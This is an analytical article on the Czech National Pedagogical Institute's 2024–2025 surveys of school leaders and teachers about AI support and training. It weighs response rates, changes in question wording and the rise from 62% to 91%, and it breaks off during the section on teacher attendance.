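# The 2025 Czech survey of schools' support for teachers on AI

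## The survey and the school system behind it

In a national survey in August and September 2025, leaders of 91% of the Czech schools that answered said their school had given its teachers some support with artificial intelligence (AI), compared with 62% a year earlier. In the same survey, 68% of teachers felt they needed further training in using AI. Both figures come from *Digitální vzdělávání ve školách* (2026) ("Digital education in schools"), a report by the National Pedagogical Institute of the Czech Republic (NPI ČR, or NPI), a state body that trains and advises teachers. The report was online by late February 2026. The figures reached a wider public on 13 August 2026, when Keményová (2026) reported them in *AI ve výuce není podvádění, říkají odborníci. Školy však potřebují jasná pravidla*, an article in the daily Hospodářské noviny. By then, teachers had taught another full school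 year since the survey.

### Schools, founders and the curriculum

The survey covers basic schools, gymnasia and secondary vocational schools. A basic school (základní škola) teaches grades 1 to 5 as a first stage and grades 6 to 9 as a second, though some small schools have only the first stage. A gymnasium is an academic secondary school. Some gymnasia take pupils from age 11 or 13, so their youngest pupils are the same age as those in the upper grades of a basic school. A secondary vocational school (střední odborná škola) combines general and occupational education. Depending on the programme, its pupils leave with the maturita (the school-leaving examination), an apprenticeship certificate or both.

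In 2025 the NPI sent its questionnaires to all 4,646 basic schools and gymnasia and all 994 secondary vocational schools. Basic schools far outnumber gymnasia, so a percentage "of Czech schools" is largely a percentage of basic schools, which have the youngest pupils.

Each public school has a founder (zřizovatel), which is a region, a municipality or a voluntary association of municipalities. The state pays the teachers, while the founder contributes to running costs and equipment. The founder's share grew on 1 January 2026, when an amendment to the Education Act made founders responsible for a category of school spending called "other non-investment expenditure".

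The main source of money for digital equipment differs by type of school. Gymnasia and vocational schools relied mostly on their founders' budgets, according to NPI ČR, whereas 52% of basic schools named the National Recovery Plan, the Czech programme for spending the European Union's post-pandemic recovery money. One basic-school leader complained to NPI ČR that this funding brought haphazard projects with tight spending rules, followed by years with little money in which nobody could plan replacements.

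Czech schools have considerable freedom over their curriculum. The state issues a framework programme (rámcový vzdělávací program, RVP) that sets out what pupils should learn, and each school writes its own programme (školní vzdělávací program, ŠVP) that spreads this content over subjects and years. NPI ČR's *Cesta škol k rozvoji digitální kompetence a informatického myšlení* (2025), an evaluation that draws on interviews at eight basic schools, describes how schools rewrote their programmes. Usually the computing teacher or the ICT coordinator (the teacher responsible for the school's digital technology) wrote a first draft, and groups of subject teachers then worked out their own parts. At some very small schools, the whole staff did the work together.

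Two schools under the same framework can therefore teach quite different things. Office software is an example from the same interviews. The latest national changes moved at least part of the work with text editors and spreadsheets out of computing lessons and into other subjects. Some of the eight schools kept it in computing anyway. Others officially assigned it to subjects such as Czech, then found that nobody was really teaching it. One coordinator described a Czech teacher who printed out pupils' typed essays, corrected the spelling and ignored the layout. Only a few schools, all very small, had an arrangement that at least partly worked.

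### The 2021 revision and project 3.1 DIGI

Those national changes also led to the survey. The ministry of education revised the framework for basic schools and gymnasia from 1 September 2021, and made a similar revision for vocational schools two years later. NPI ČR describes two main changes. A new subject, informatics, replaced the old "information and communication technologies" and shifted the focus to data, algorithms and basic programming. "Digital competence" also joined the six existing key competences that every subject has to develop. Teachers of history or biology now had to help pupils choose digital tools, judge information they find online and think about the effects of the technology they use.

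Basic schools had until the school year 2024/25 to switch, and gymnasia and vocational schools had until 2025/26. Among the vocational schools in the 2025 survey, 69% began teaching under their revised programme only that year, so many of them received the questionnaire just as they were making the change.

The revision followed a 2014 digital education strategy and came into force more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was not designed around generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request). But teachers who have to cover the sensible use of digital tools in every subject will soon encounter chatbots, and the institute helping schools with the revision ended up answering questions about them.

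That help came through a project called 3.1 DIGI, which the National Recovery Plan paid for and the NPI ran from 2022 to 2025. It offered seminars, webinars, workshops for whole staffs, mentoring and written materials, and its network of "IT guru" consultants advised schools on buying and managing equipment. The courses were free and voluntary. The NPI counted 43,106 teachers and school leaders who had taken part by 30 June 2025, from 4,886 of the 5,411 schools it monitored. The targets had been 10,400 people and 3,370 schools.

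Most of this teaching concerned the revision, but the programme also covered AI. A webinar introducing generative AI to teachers drew participants from 1,560 schools, about a third of those that took part in the project. Only one other course, an introduction to algorithms and programming, reached more schools.

### Four waves of questions

The survey has run every year since 2022, and the NPI used it to evaluate the project. NPI ČR's *Připravenost základních škol a gymnázií na výuku podle revidovaného RVP* (2022) gives the results of the pilot, which went to the leaders of 4,601 basic schools and gymnasia in September 2022. Leaders of 1,984 schools responded, but 387 of them did not finish. To learn how ready schools were for the new curriculum, the institute asked who was coordinating the work, how hard it had been, whether the school had qualified computing teachers and what help it still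 needed.

In 2023 the NPI added a questionnaire for teachers, and the topics now included AI. That year's survey ran from 12 September to 13 October, and NPI ČR reports that 816 heads and 754 teachers responded. *Jak jsou na tom školy se zaváděním ICT revizí*, NPI ČR's report on the leaders' answers, gives figures on whether schools allowed AI, how they obtained access to chatbots and whether they had given teachers any support with AI. More than half of the leaders said their school had provided no such support and did not plan to, and a further 30% said theirs had provided none so far but intended to.

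The timing of these questions makes sense given how new the tools were. In NPI ČR's comparison of the survey's first three waves, nearly a third of teachers had not yet come across AI in 2023, and a tenth had not in 2024. The comparison has AI figures only for those two years, so the AI data cover a shorter period than the survey itself.

Secondary vocational schools joined the survey in 2024. Their leaders received a questionnaire of 63 questions, which NPI ČR kept open from 29 August to 30 September. One leader answered for each school in 2022 and 2023. NPI ČR allowed several leaders per school to answer in 2024, then returned to one in 2025.

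The 2025 wave ran from 25 August to 30 September, with separate questionnaires for leaders and teachers at all three types of school. It had 6,180 respondents. The subject had widened from readiness for the revision to digital education in general, and the report included a separate chapter on AI.

It is unclear whether the survey ran in 2026. NPI ČR describes the 2025 survey as "poslední" in the series, which can mean either "latest" or "last" in Czech. The project's end in 2025 suggests "last", since the surveys served to evaluate it, and an NPI ČR infographic also dates the project team "until 2025". But Keményová, writing in August 2026, still called the survey annual and said it last ran at the start of the 2025/26 school year. No results from a 2026 wave have been found, but this is weak evidence because the NPI did not publish the autumn 2025 answers until early 2026. The 2025 figures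 are the most recent ones known from the series.

### What the NPI itself offered on AI

The NPI had been advising schools on AI for more than two years before its 2025 survey. According to Keményová, in spring 2023 it set up an expert working group on bringing AI into schools, which wrote recommendations for heads, teachers, pupils and parents. The group advised teachers to learn about AI, teach pupils to ask good questions and look for errors, and hold pupils responsible for whatever they produce with it. The institute wanted to keep schools from ignoring or banning AI tools just because they were unfamiliar.

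The sheet for heads, NPI ČR's *Doporučení pro využívání umělé inteligence na základních a středních školách*, makes seven recommendations. It first advises schools to agree on common rules for AI rather than ban or ignore it, because pupils will use it regardless. Heads should support their teachers with workshops, training and the exchange of experience, and involve teachers and pupils in decisions about AI, perhaps at a school round table. To protect privacy, they should observe the tools' age limits, explain what data the school collects and obtain parents' consent before using AI in lessons.

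The sheet warns that if heads do nothing, a teacher may have AI write an assignment, a pupil may have AI complete it, and the teacher may then have AI mark the result. It recommends strengthening everyone's sense that people remain responsible for the work. The recommendations are optional, and they come with an editable template so that schools can adapt them, much as they adapt the national curriculum.

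More practical guides followed just before the start of the 2024/25 school year, when the NPI issued three sets of questions and answers on AI as a virtual assistant, AI in teaching, and AI and the law. The education ministry announced them in MŠMT's *Návody pro učitele, jak na umělou inteligenci ve škole* (2024). NPI ČR's *Umělá inteligence jako asistent učitele* (2025), a two-page guide made with the initiative aidoskol.cz, returned to the first topic. It suggests using a chatbot to draft lesson plans, quiz questions, written assessments of pupils or a letter to parents, and advises teachers to tell the chatbot their role, the level of the pupils and the aim of the lesson. It also tells them to upload only public materials under an open licence and to be careful with personal data. The guide dates from November 2025, after the survey had closed, so it cannot have influenced the answers,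 though the earlier materials could have.

The institute also trained almost 15,000 educators in AI over three years, according to Keményová. MŠMT's yearbook, *Vzdělávání v roce 2025 v datech*, mentions guidance on AI that the ministry gave schools jointly with the NPI.

The NPI thus both measured support for teachers and supplied some of it. If a head sent staff to an NPI webinar or passed round an NPI guide, that could reasonably count as support from the school, and it would appear in the survey as a sign of progress. The NPI also had an interest in the answers because it was using the surveys to judge its own project. Respondents knew that the NPI was running the survey, and heads whose schools had taken its free courses may have been inclined to answer favourably.

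None of this is evidence that the NPI distorted the figures, and its report includes many findings that reflect poorly on the project. For instance, a third of school leaders still considered their teachers' digital skills insufficient for the revised curriculum, four years after it came into force and after tens of thousands of people had attended the courses. The more likely weakness is that the survey relied on leaders reporting voluntarily on their own schools, to an institute that many of them already dealt with, and no outsider checked what the support had consisted of.

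## What school leaders reported in 2025

### The questionnaire and the schools that answered

The 2025 questionnaires reached schools a week before lessons began, and schools could reply until the end of the first month of the school year. Participation was voluntary, and leaders decided whether to pass the teachers' questionnaire on to their staff. NPI ČR estimates that each questionnaire took about 30 minutes.

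Because one leader answered for each school, a village school with a few teachers counts as much in the leaders' results as a large city gymnasium. Leaders answered questions about AI as well as the revised curriculum, pupils' digital skills, phones in school, contact with parents, money for equipment and the training of teachers. They had an average of 25.9 years in the profession.

| Type of school | Schools the NPI contacted | Leaders who replied | Response rate |
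|---|---|---|---|
| Basic schools and gymnasia | 4,646 | 867 | 19% |
| Secondary vocational schools | 994 | 316 | 32% |
| All | 5,640 | 1,183 | 21% |

Of the 867 leaders in the first row, 757 came from basic schools, 106 from gymnasia and four from schools that are both. Vocational schools were more likely to reply than the others, so they make up 27% of the replies but only 18% of the schools contacted. This imbalance barely affects the figure on AI support. Even if all 316 vocational schools had given support, the share among the remaining schools would be about 88%, and weighting the two groups by their shares of the schools contacted would lower the total only from 91% to 90%.

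### What the 91% includes

Some support with AI was reported by 91% of leaders, while 1% said that their school had given none and did not plan to. The remaining 8% or so presumably led schools that had given none yet but intended to.

Training and workshops were the most common form of support, offered by 82% of schools. Written methods or guides were offered by 43%, examples of good practice by 29%, and individual consultations by 26%. Leaders could name several forms, and the percentages add up to 180, so schools that gave any support named about two forms on average. Since 91% of schools gave some support but only 82% offered training, roughly one supportive school in ten offered only guides, examples or consultations.

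Some of these categories are loose. The Czech verb that NPI ČR uses for the training, "zprostředkovat", means to arrange or mediate, so it covers sessions that an outside organisation ran. The category "drew on examples of good practice" is vaguer, since it could describe regular demonstration lessons or a link that someone sent to colleagues.

The headline figure of 91% counts a school as supporting its teachers whether it held one afternoon workshop or gave staff a year of individual mentoring. It doesn't show how many hours of support teachers received, what they learned, or how many took part. A head could truthfully report support after sending two out of forty teachers to a webinar. The number of teachers reached matters a great deal because the share of teachers with AI training barely changed from 2024, while the share of supporting schools rose from 62%.

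The period the figure covers is uncertain too. Keményová wrote that 91% of schools gave such support "last year". But in the 2024 questionnaire, as NPI ČR reproduces it, the question was what support with AI leaders had provided to their teaching staff, with no period named. If the institute kept that wording in 2025, the 91% would be the share of schools that had ever given support, including any whose only workshop was in spring 2024.

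Leaders' other answers suggest that short group training dominates partly because leaders prefer to pay for single events that many teachers can attend together. After webinars, they most wanted sessions for several teachers from the same school. They were also most willing to pay for these sessions and for one-day in-person courses (89%, against 28% for theoretical articles). Demand for individual mentoring was lower, although leaders were fairly willing to pay for it.

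In the same survey, 93% of leaders said that teachers needed further training in digital trends. The question was about digital technology in general, so the answers don't directly measure what leaders thought of the AI workshops, but they do show that leaders could report that their school supported teachers and still consider those teachers underprepared.

### How many leaders answered the question on AI

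The 91% may not be a share of all 1,183 leaders, because not all of them answered every question. For example, a question about the importance of various digital skills has only 1,004 answers, even though NPI ČR labels it as a question for all leaders. The running text of the report doesn't give the number of answers to the question on AI support. It refers to 91% "of all schools", but "all" most likely means the three types of school taken together, since the preceding figures are for each type separately.

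In the 2024 wave, NPI ČR counted 950 leaders from basic schools and gymnasia, but only 622 answered the question on AI support. The institute had put this question only to leaders who had already come across AI. This filter probably explains little of the drop, since only 684 leaders answered the questions on motivation, which were for everybody. Most of the missing leaders had stopped filling in the questionnaire. *Připravenost škol na rozvoj digitálních kompetencí*, NPI ČR's 2024 report on vocational school leaders, used the answers of 287 people, 72 of whom had also not finished.

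In 2025 the NPI again limited at least one AI question, on the school's approach to pupils' and teachers' use of AI, to leaders who had come across AI. A similar filter on the question about AI support would have excluded very few leaders, because almost all of them used AI by then. Many more could have left the questionnaire unfinished. If leaders dropped out at the 2024 rate, about 775 answered the support question, and the effective response rate was 14% instead of 21%.

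Dropouts may also bias the results. School leaders with little interest in digital technology are more likely to abandon a half-hour questionnaire about it, so those who finish may well run schools that do more with AI.

### What a 21% response allows

The NPI asked every school, and 1,183 replied while 4,457 did not. The national share therefore depends mostly on schools about which the survey has no information. The 91% would have a margin of error of only about 1.5 percentage points in either direction if the schools that replied were a random sample, which they are not.

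About 1,077 responding schools gave teachers support on AI, which is 19% of the 5,640 schools contacted. The replies are consistent with any national share from 19%, if none of the schools that did not reply gave support, to 98%, if all of them did. Each 10-point increase in the share among schools that did not reply raises the national share by about 8 points.

| Share of silent schools that gave support | Resulting share of all schools |
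|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 91% | 91% |
| 100% | 98% |

Fewer answers to the AI question would change these estimates little. With 775 answers, the national share would be between about 13% and 99%, and if 70% of the other schools gave support, it would be 73% instead of 74%.

Neither the lower limit of 19% nor the upper limit is believable. The true figure could be 19% only if none of the 4,457 schools that did not respond had held a workshop or handed out a guide, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT and with free state training available. Even if every responding school was among the 1,560 that took part in the NPI's introductory webinar on generative AI, several hundred non-responding schools must have taken part too. Some participants may have signed up on their own initiative, which a head would not necessarily count as the school's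 support, but it is very unlikely that all of them did. The upper limit requires every non-responding school to have given support, even though 9% of the responding schools had not and schools that answer a survey on digital education are probably the more active ones.

The national share would be below half only if fewer than 39% of the schools that did not reply had given support, well under half the rate among schools that replied. The two groups would have to be very different for that to be true, so it is reasonably safe to say that most Czech schools had given their teachers some support by September 2025. Whether nine in ten had done so depends on how similar the schools that did not reply are to those that did.

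### Which schools chose to answer

NPI ČR compared its respondents with schools nationally on one measure, using data the education ministry collected separately in 2025 on when basic schools and gymnasia had begun teaching under the revised curriculum. The responding schools had started somewhat earlier than the national average. NPI ČR calls them the "more active" ones but says the difference is not large. For example, 1% of the responding basic schools had waited until the last permitted year, compared with 2% of all basic schools.

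The institute deserves credit for publishing this useful evidence, since it points to a bias in the survey's own results. It also makes a huge gap between responding and silent schools less likely. But adoption of the revised curriculum is an imperfect guide to support with AI. Every school had to adopt the revision by a deadline, so schools could differ only in how early they did it. Support with AI was optional, which leaves more room for enthusiastic and indifferent heads to differ. The comparison also left out vocational schools, because the NPI had only its own survey for them. The report's chapter on methods mentions no weighting to correct for the bias.

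Nearly all Czech schools, about 8,700 including nursery schools and higher vocational schools, took part in another survey, on teacher numbers and qualifications. *Stav zajištění výuky učiteli* (2025), an issue of an education newsletter on the state portal edu.gov.cz, describes the survey, which ran from 22 April to 12 May 2025. The ministry would have learned more about the national share from a single question about AI support in a survey of that kind than it could from the NPI's much longer questionnaire.

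A national figure between the mid-70s and about 90% seems the most reasonable guess. This range assumes that schools that didn't respond were less active than those that did, but not drastically so. The survey data can't narrow it.

### Whether leaders had reason to overstate

All these calculations assume that the leaders answered accurately. Leaders could easily recognise the favourable answer, since it matched NPI ČR's advice to heads. They were also not fully anonymous to the institute. In 2024, NPI ČR used internal data to find that 202 of its 287 respondents from vocational schools, or 70%, led schools that were receiving its support, so it must have been able to connect questionnaires with schools. The 2025 rule of one leader per school also required it to tell schools apart.

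The 70% figure does not show that the NPI's clients were overrepresented, because there is no matching figure for all vocational schools at the time. By mid-2025 the institute's project had reached about 90% of the schools it monitored, so contact with the NPI was not unusual. But because so many responding schools had dealt with the institute, any inclination to please it could have been widespread.

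School leaders tended to take a rosy view. In 2025, 99% said their school had improved in the digital area over the previous three years, so the answer barely distinguishes one school from another. Only 54% considered current funding sufficient to maintain and replace digital equipment, but leaders had an obvious reason to complain about funding to a state body. Only a tenth said their school had a worked-out strategy for AI, which is more telling because they had no evident advantage in admitting that they lacked one.

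Comparing leaders' and teachers' answers from the 2024 wave gives a better idea of where leaders exaggerate. In basic schools and gymnasia, NPI ČR found that 92% of leaders but only 75% of teachers said that help was available when technology failed. 86% of leaders believed that most teachers had a say in revising the school's programme, while 71% of teachers said they had been involved. The two groups nearly agreed on whether teachers had received training in digital safety, at 86% and 82%. The pattern was the same when NPI ČR compared only leaders and teachers from the same schools, so it isn't merely a result of the two groups coming from different schools.

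Leaders thus seem more reliable about whether training took place than about how well something works for their staff. This supports the 91% figure, which rests largely on whether workshops and courses took place. The 2024 answers on AI training also fit this pattern for basic schools and gymnasia, where leaders' and teachers' reports agreed once NPI ČR compared them within the same schools. In vocational schools, 72% of leaders said their school had organised training or support with AI, while 63% of teachers said they had attended such training. That gap remained within the same schools, though NPI ČR warns that very few leaders were left in the comparison. The gap also need not mean that anyone exaggerated, since some teachers may miss a workshop that their school holds.

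## How far the rise from 62% to 91% can be trusted

Between 2024 and 2025, the NPI changed both the answers that leaders could give and the rule on who could answer, which makes the rise harder to trust. An annual survey can measure change better than it measures a level. If the schools that answer are always somewhat keener on technology than the rest, this bias largely cancels out when one year's figure is subtracted from another's. But it only cancels out if the question and the kind of respondent stay the same.

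### The figures for 2023 and 2024

In autumn 2023, 73% of leaders from basic schools and gymnasia said their school had given teachers no support with AI. A year later the share was 41%. Among vocational schools, the share in 2024 was 28%.

The question was the same in both years, and leaders chose one of five answers.

| Leader's answer | Basic schools and gymnasia, 2023 | Basic schools and gymnasia, 2024 | Vocational schools, 2024 |
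|---|---|---|---|
| None, and none planned | 43% | 16% | 8% |
| None yet, but planned by the end of the calendar year | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Organised training for teaching staff | 15% | 43% | 59% |
| Organised training and discuss AI with pupils, parents or others | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| Other | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Number of answers | 634 | 622 | 206 |

The middle column adds up to 101% because of rounding. In its first report on the leaders' answers for 2023, the institute put the share with no support and no plans at more than half, but in its later comparison of the waves it put the share at 43%. The reason for the difference is unclear. The table uses the later figures because the institute prepared them for comparison with 2024.

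The 62% for 2024 comes from these answers. NPI ČR gives 59% for basic schools and gymnasia and 72% for vocational schools, the shares left after subtracting the two "none" answers. These shares equal about 367 of 622 leaders and 148 of 206, or 515 of 828 (62%) in total. The institute therefore seems to have pooled the leaders without weighting.

NPI ČR also chose a fairly generous definition of support for 2024. In its original report on vocational schools, it said that 67% of them supported their teachers' development in AI, counting only those that had organised training. The 72% it now gives for those schools in 2024 also counts the answer "other". If it had used the narrower definition for all schools, the 2024 figure would have been 56% instead of 62%, and the rise to 91% would have looked larger. So there is no sign that it picked a low starting point to make its project look better.

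A school could answer "other" while offering teachers very little support. NPI ČR sorted the ten "other" answers from vocational leaders by type. Five described an individual approach, and one of these leaders explained that teachers could find the training they needed themselves. Three mentioned sharing good practice, for example in informal discussions between colleagues, and two mentioned external seminars. The 62% therefore already includes some schools that did little more than let teachers manage on their own.

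### How the 2025 question differed

In 2025 leaders could name several forms of support, including written guides. The 2024 list had no answer for a school that had only passed round a guide. Its head had to choose between "other" and one of the "none" answers, and a busy head could easily have decided that a guide didn't amount to support. A list of specific forms may also remind leaders of support they would otherwise forget.

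The exact wording of the 2025 question and the group of leaders who received it are unknown. NPI ČR directs readers to its website for the questionnaires, but a search turned up no copy of the 2025 one, so it is unclear whether the question named a period or had an "other" category too.

NPI ČR also changed its question about how teachers use AI, from what they used it for to how often they used it. For that question, it prints the old and new wording in a footnote of the report and calls the comparison with earlier years only "indicative". The running text includes no such warning about support, and puts 62% and 91% side by side as if they measured the same thing.

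The description of training may also have changed. In 2024 leaders could say that they had "organised" training (organizovali), which is narrower than "arranged", the word used in the 2025 results. The difference may be only in the report's wording. If the questionnaire's wording changed too, some schools could have moved from "none" or "other" to "training" without doing anything new.

### Comparing training with training

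The closest comparison is on training, the form of support that appears in both years. In 2024, 52% of leaders from basic schools and gymnasia said their school had organised training, combining the two answers that mention it. In 2025 the figure was 82%, but that covers all schools, including vocational schools, which had been more active in 2024.

One way to deal with this mismatch is to include vocational schools in the 2024 figure. In those schools, 67% of leaders reported training, which brings the share for all three types of school to about 56%. On this basis, the share rose by 26 percentage points.

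The other way is to take the vocational schools out of the 2025 figure. NPI ČR doesn't give the share with training by type of school in its text, but a minimum for the basic schools and gymnasia can be calculated. If all 316 vocational schools had arranged training, about 75% of the other schools would have to have done so for the total to reach 82%. That is 23 points above their 2024 level, and the true rise was probably larger, because some vocational schools must have arranged none.

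| What is compared | 2024 | 2025 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any support, all types of school | 62% | 91% | 29 |
| Training, all types of school | 56% | 82% | 26 |
| Training, basic schools and gymnasia | 52% | at least 75% | at least 23 |
| Any support in 2024, only training in 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 |

The last row is deliberately biased against a rise. It keeps every vague "other" answer in the 2024 figure and excludes every school that offered only guides, examples or consultations in 2025. Even so, 20 of the 29 points remain, so the new categories can't have produced most of the rise by themselves. Schools that gave support without training rose only from about 6% of the total in 2024 to 9% in 2025.

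This calculation doesn't remove the problem with the words "organised" and "arranged". Some heads may have answered "none" in 2024 even though their teachers had attended an outside webinar, then counted the same webinar as training a year later. Nobody knows how many did this, but if it was a quarter of the schools that reported no support in 2024, the comparable 2024 figure for training would be about 65%, and the rise would shrink from 26 to 17 points. A quarter seems high, though, because most of the leaders who reported no support said they intended to provide some within months, so they evidently had in mind something they had not yet done.

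### What schools had planned to do

Schools' plans are another check on the rise. In September 2024, 59% of basic schools and gymnasia had given teachers support on AI, and another 25% planned to by the end of December. If all of those schools had followed through, 84% would have given support by the new year. The total would have been 92% for vocational schools and 86% for all schools.

If every school that had plans in 2024 had carried them out, the share would have risen to 86%. To reach the 91% reported in autumn 2025, about a third of the schools without plans would also have had to do something. They had another eight months after December to do so, and free courses from the NPI were still available for part of that time.

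Schools' plans were a good forecast of the total the year before. In 2023, 27% of basic schools and gymnasia had given support and another 30% planned to by December, a total of 57%. In 2024, the share that had given support was 59%. This match doesn't prove that the schools with plans were the ones that acted, since some probably dropped their plans while others acted without having had any. But a change of wording can't explain it, because the NPI used the same question and answer options in both years.

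Judging by the change in the totals, about 44% of the basic schools and gymnasia that gave no support in 2023 had given some by 2024. If schools without support in 2024 had started at the same rate, the 2025 figure would have been about 79%. For the figure to reach 91%, about 76% of those schools had to start within the year.

However, the schools' plans give a reason to expect a faster pace. In 2023, only 41% of the schools without support planned to provide it by December. In 2024, with vocational schools included, 63% did. Most of the schools still without support were therefore late rather than reluctant. This makes the forecast from the plans more convincing than the one from the earlier pace. It leaves about 5 points of the 91% to be explained by schools that provided support without having planned to, the changed question or a difference in who answered.

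The share of schools with no support and no plans also fell, from 14% of all schools in 2024 to 1% in 2025. The new categories could have contributed to this, because a reluctant head who had once forwarded a guide no longer had to answer "none", but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall. By 2025, very few of the heads who answered openly rejected any support for teachers.

### Support given so far

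The 2024 question didn't specify a period, so a school that had once held a workshop could report support in every later wave. For a fixed group of schools, the share can therefore only rise or stay level, unless some schools answer wrongly, for example because a new head doesn't know what a predecessor arranged.

The share of schools that have ever given teachers support on AI tends to rise over time, even if schools are giving it less often, so a rise is less remarkable than it would be for most survey figures. If the 2025 question counted every school that had ever given support, the 29-point rise would represent schools that first did so between the two surveys. The 62% that had already given some could have done much more in the year between the surveys or nothing at all, so the share of schools active in that year could be anywhere from 29% to 91%.

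Keményová treats the top of this range as a fact when she says that schools gave the support "last year". NPI ČR encourages this reading by writing that 62% of schools provided support "in 2024" and 91% "in 2025", which sounds like two separate years of activity. But those are the years in which leaders answered the surveys. Both surveys closed at the end of September, so neither could have covered a full calendar year.

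If the NPI did name a period in 2025, such as the previous school year, the comparison would instead understate the rise, because schools whose only support dated from 2023 would have dropped out of the 2025 figure. Nothing in the institute's account suggests such a change, but without the questionnaire it remains possible.

### Different leaders and different schools

Several leaders from one school could answer in 2024, so the 62% is a share of leaders, while the 91% is a share of schools. Among vocational schools, NPI ČR received 287 usable questionnaires from 235 schools. One school sent 13, of which eight were complete. Counting those eight as a single answer would put the vocational figure between 71% and 75% instead of 72%, depending on what the eight answers were.

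In basic schools and gymnasia, an average of 1.18 leaders per school answered, so roughly 15% of the answers were extra ones from schools already represented. Schools with several deputy heads tend to be large, and large schools may find it easier to put on a workshop. If the extra answers came from schools that were 20 points more likely to give support, removing them would lower the 59% to 56%, and the published rise would be slightly too small.

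The mix of school types explains almost none of the rise. Leaders of vocational schools gave 25% of the answers behind the 2024 figure and made up 27% of the leaders who replied in 2025. With a gap of 13 points between vocational and other schools, this shift would add only about a quarter of a point to the total. The mix would matter much more in a comparison between the 91% and the 2023 figure of 27%, which doesn't include vocational schools.

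The published rise also looks too small because the 2024 question left out leaders who had not yet come across AI. Based on leaders' answers about their own use of AI, this excluded about 60 leaders in basic schools and gymnasia and nine in vocational schools. Few of their schools were probably training teachers in AI. If none were, the 2024 share among all leaders who got that far in the questionnaire was 57%, not 62%. By 2025 almost every leader used AI, so leaving out those who had never come across it would have barely changed that year's result.

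This filter seems to have excluded only ten leaders in 2023, which is puzzling because AI tools were much less familiar then than in 2024. That year 644 leaders answered the questions on motivation, which were for everyone, and 634 answered the one on AI support. The NPI may have put the question to nearly everybody. In that case, the fair comparison for basic schools and gymnasia would be a rise of 27 points instead of 32, from 27% to about 54%, which is slightly below the 57% that the plans implied.

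The rise between 2024 and 2025 is too large to be due to chance. If both groups had been random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points in either direction. A more serious possibility is that different kinds of schools volunteered, since each wave drew its own set of schools. The list of schools contacted also changed, with the NPI approaching 837 vocational schools in 2024 and 994 in 2025.

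One rough check on whether the 2025 respondents were more enthusiastic than earlier ones is how early their basic schools started teaching under the revised curriculum. In the 2023 wave, 64% came from schools that had started in 2021 or 2022, and in the 2024 wave, 59% did. For 2025, NPI ČR reports that more than half of the basic schools started within the first two years. This comparison is imprecise, but it gives no reason to think that the survey had attracted a much more active group.

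### The schools that answered every year

The best way to rule out a change of respondents as the cause of the rise is to follow the same schools. The NPI did this up to 2024 with the 136 basic schools and gymnasia that had taken part in 2022, 2023 and 2024. They were about 3% of those it had contacted in 2022. The 2022 pilot did not cover AI support, so only 2023 and 2024 can be compared.

| | All respondents, 2023 | All respondents, 2024 | Repeat schools, 2023 | Repeat schools, 2024 |
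|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support so far | 73% | 41% | 65% | 35% |
| Organised training | 19% | 52% | 22% | 55% |
| Number of answers | 634 | 622 | 117 | 110 |

Training rose by 33 points both among all respondents and among the repeat schools. The share without support fell by 32 points in the first group and 30 in the second. The repeat schools' plans were again close to what they later did. 35% had given support in 2023 and another 27% planned to, a total of 62%, and the actual share a year later was 65%.

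The institute calls these results indicative, and with so few answers the margin of error on the change is about 12 points. The group was also not exactly the same, because several leaders per school could answer in 2024 and some schools had dropped out before reaching the AI questions. Still, the close agreement makes it unlikely that the rise from 2023 to 2024 came from a change in which schools answered.

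Support was also 6 to 8 points higher in the repeat schools than in the rest, at both the start and the end. Leaders who fill in a long questionnaire on digital education three years running are presumably more interested in the subject. This fits the suspicion that schools which never reply give less support, and it is a reason to trust the rise more than the percentages themselves.

The institute's report has no such comparison for 2025 in its text, so the repeat schools can't confirm the rise from 62% to 91%. They do show that a rise of about 30 points in one year has happened in this survey when the question and many of the schools stayed the same. The most useful addition to the published figures would be the 2025 comparison, which the NPI could presumably produce from its own data because it matched schools between earlier waves.

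### How much of the rise survives

Among the schools that answered, there is good evidence that the share that had ever given support rose by at least 20 points. The rise holds up under the strictest treatment of the new categories, and it matches what leaders said in 2024 they were about to do. It would be less than 20 points only if many heads had relabelled old activities as training. The filter on leaders who had not come across AI makes the measured rise smaller, and the extra answers from large schools probably do too. The full 29 points may be right, but the two questions are too different to establish it.

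The change is less certain for Czech schools as a whole, because about four in five did not answer in 2025. The share among those schools could have risen more slowly, or it could have risen faster as they caught up with schools that had little room left to improve. A large national increase is still much more plausible than no increase, because the share among responding schools rose so much in two successive years.

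The number of schools that had begun supporting teachers on AI rose, which is compatible with the nearly unchanged share of teachers who had attended any AI training.

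## What teachers reported about training

In the 2025 survey, 69% of responding teachers said they had taken training in using AI for teaching, according to NPI ČR. In 2024, the figure was 65% in basic schools and gymnasia and 63% in vocational schools. The share of teachers with training seemed to rise only slightly, although the share of schools arranging it had risen sharply. NPI ČR took this as a sign that the same teachers repeatedly attend training while the rest don't attend any. The survey can't support that conclusion, and the share of teachers with training probably rose more than the published figures suggest.

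### How the questionnaire reached teachers

The NPI reached teachers through school leaders, sending each school one questionnaire for the leader and another that the leader could forward to the staff.

| Type of school | Schools contacted | Schools with a reply from a teacher | Share of schools | Teachers who replied | Teachers per school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic schools and gymnasia | 4,646 | 641 | 14% | 3,499 | 5.5 |
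| Secondary vocational schools | 994 | 197 | 20% | 1,498 | 7.6 |
| All | 5,640 | 838 | 15% | 4,997 | 6.0 |

Teachers could take part only if their school's leader forwarded the questionnaire and they then chose to spend half an hour on it. NPI ČR doesn't state how many leaders forwarded the questionnaire or how many teachers worked at their schools, so the response rate for teachers can't be calculated.

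Both decisions probably favoured people with an interest in digital technology. The second matters less at schools where the head asked everyone to fill in the questionnaire. In the 2024 wave for vocational schools, NPI ČR received replies from teachers at 82 schools. Only one teacher replied at 36 of them, but one school sent 45 replies, which is hard to explain by individual enthusiasm alone.

In the same 2024 wave, the NPI used answers from 453 vocational teachers, 81% of whom worked at schools receiving its support. Roughly a quarter taught computing, which is probably a higher share than at a typical school. The respondents also included 36 deputy heads, some of whom may have helped to organise the training they reported attending.

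Teachers' and leaders' percentages also measure different things. Unlike the leaders' results, the teachers' results give far more weight to a large school where many staff replied than to a village school, because each teacher counts once.

### Attendance in 2024 and 2025

Pooling the two groups of teachers from 2024 gives 64%, so the published share rose by about 5 points. The margin of error on that change would be about 3 points if the NPI had picked teachers at random. The actual margin is wider because colleagues tend to go to the same workshops. If a school holds a workshop for its whole staff, 45 replies from that school provide little more information about attendance than five would.

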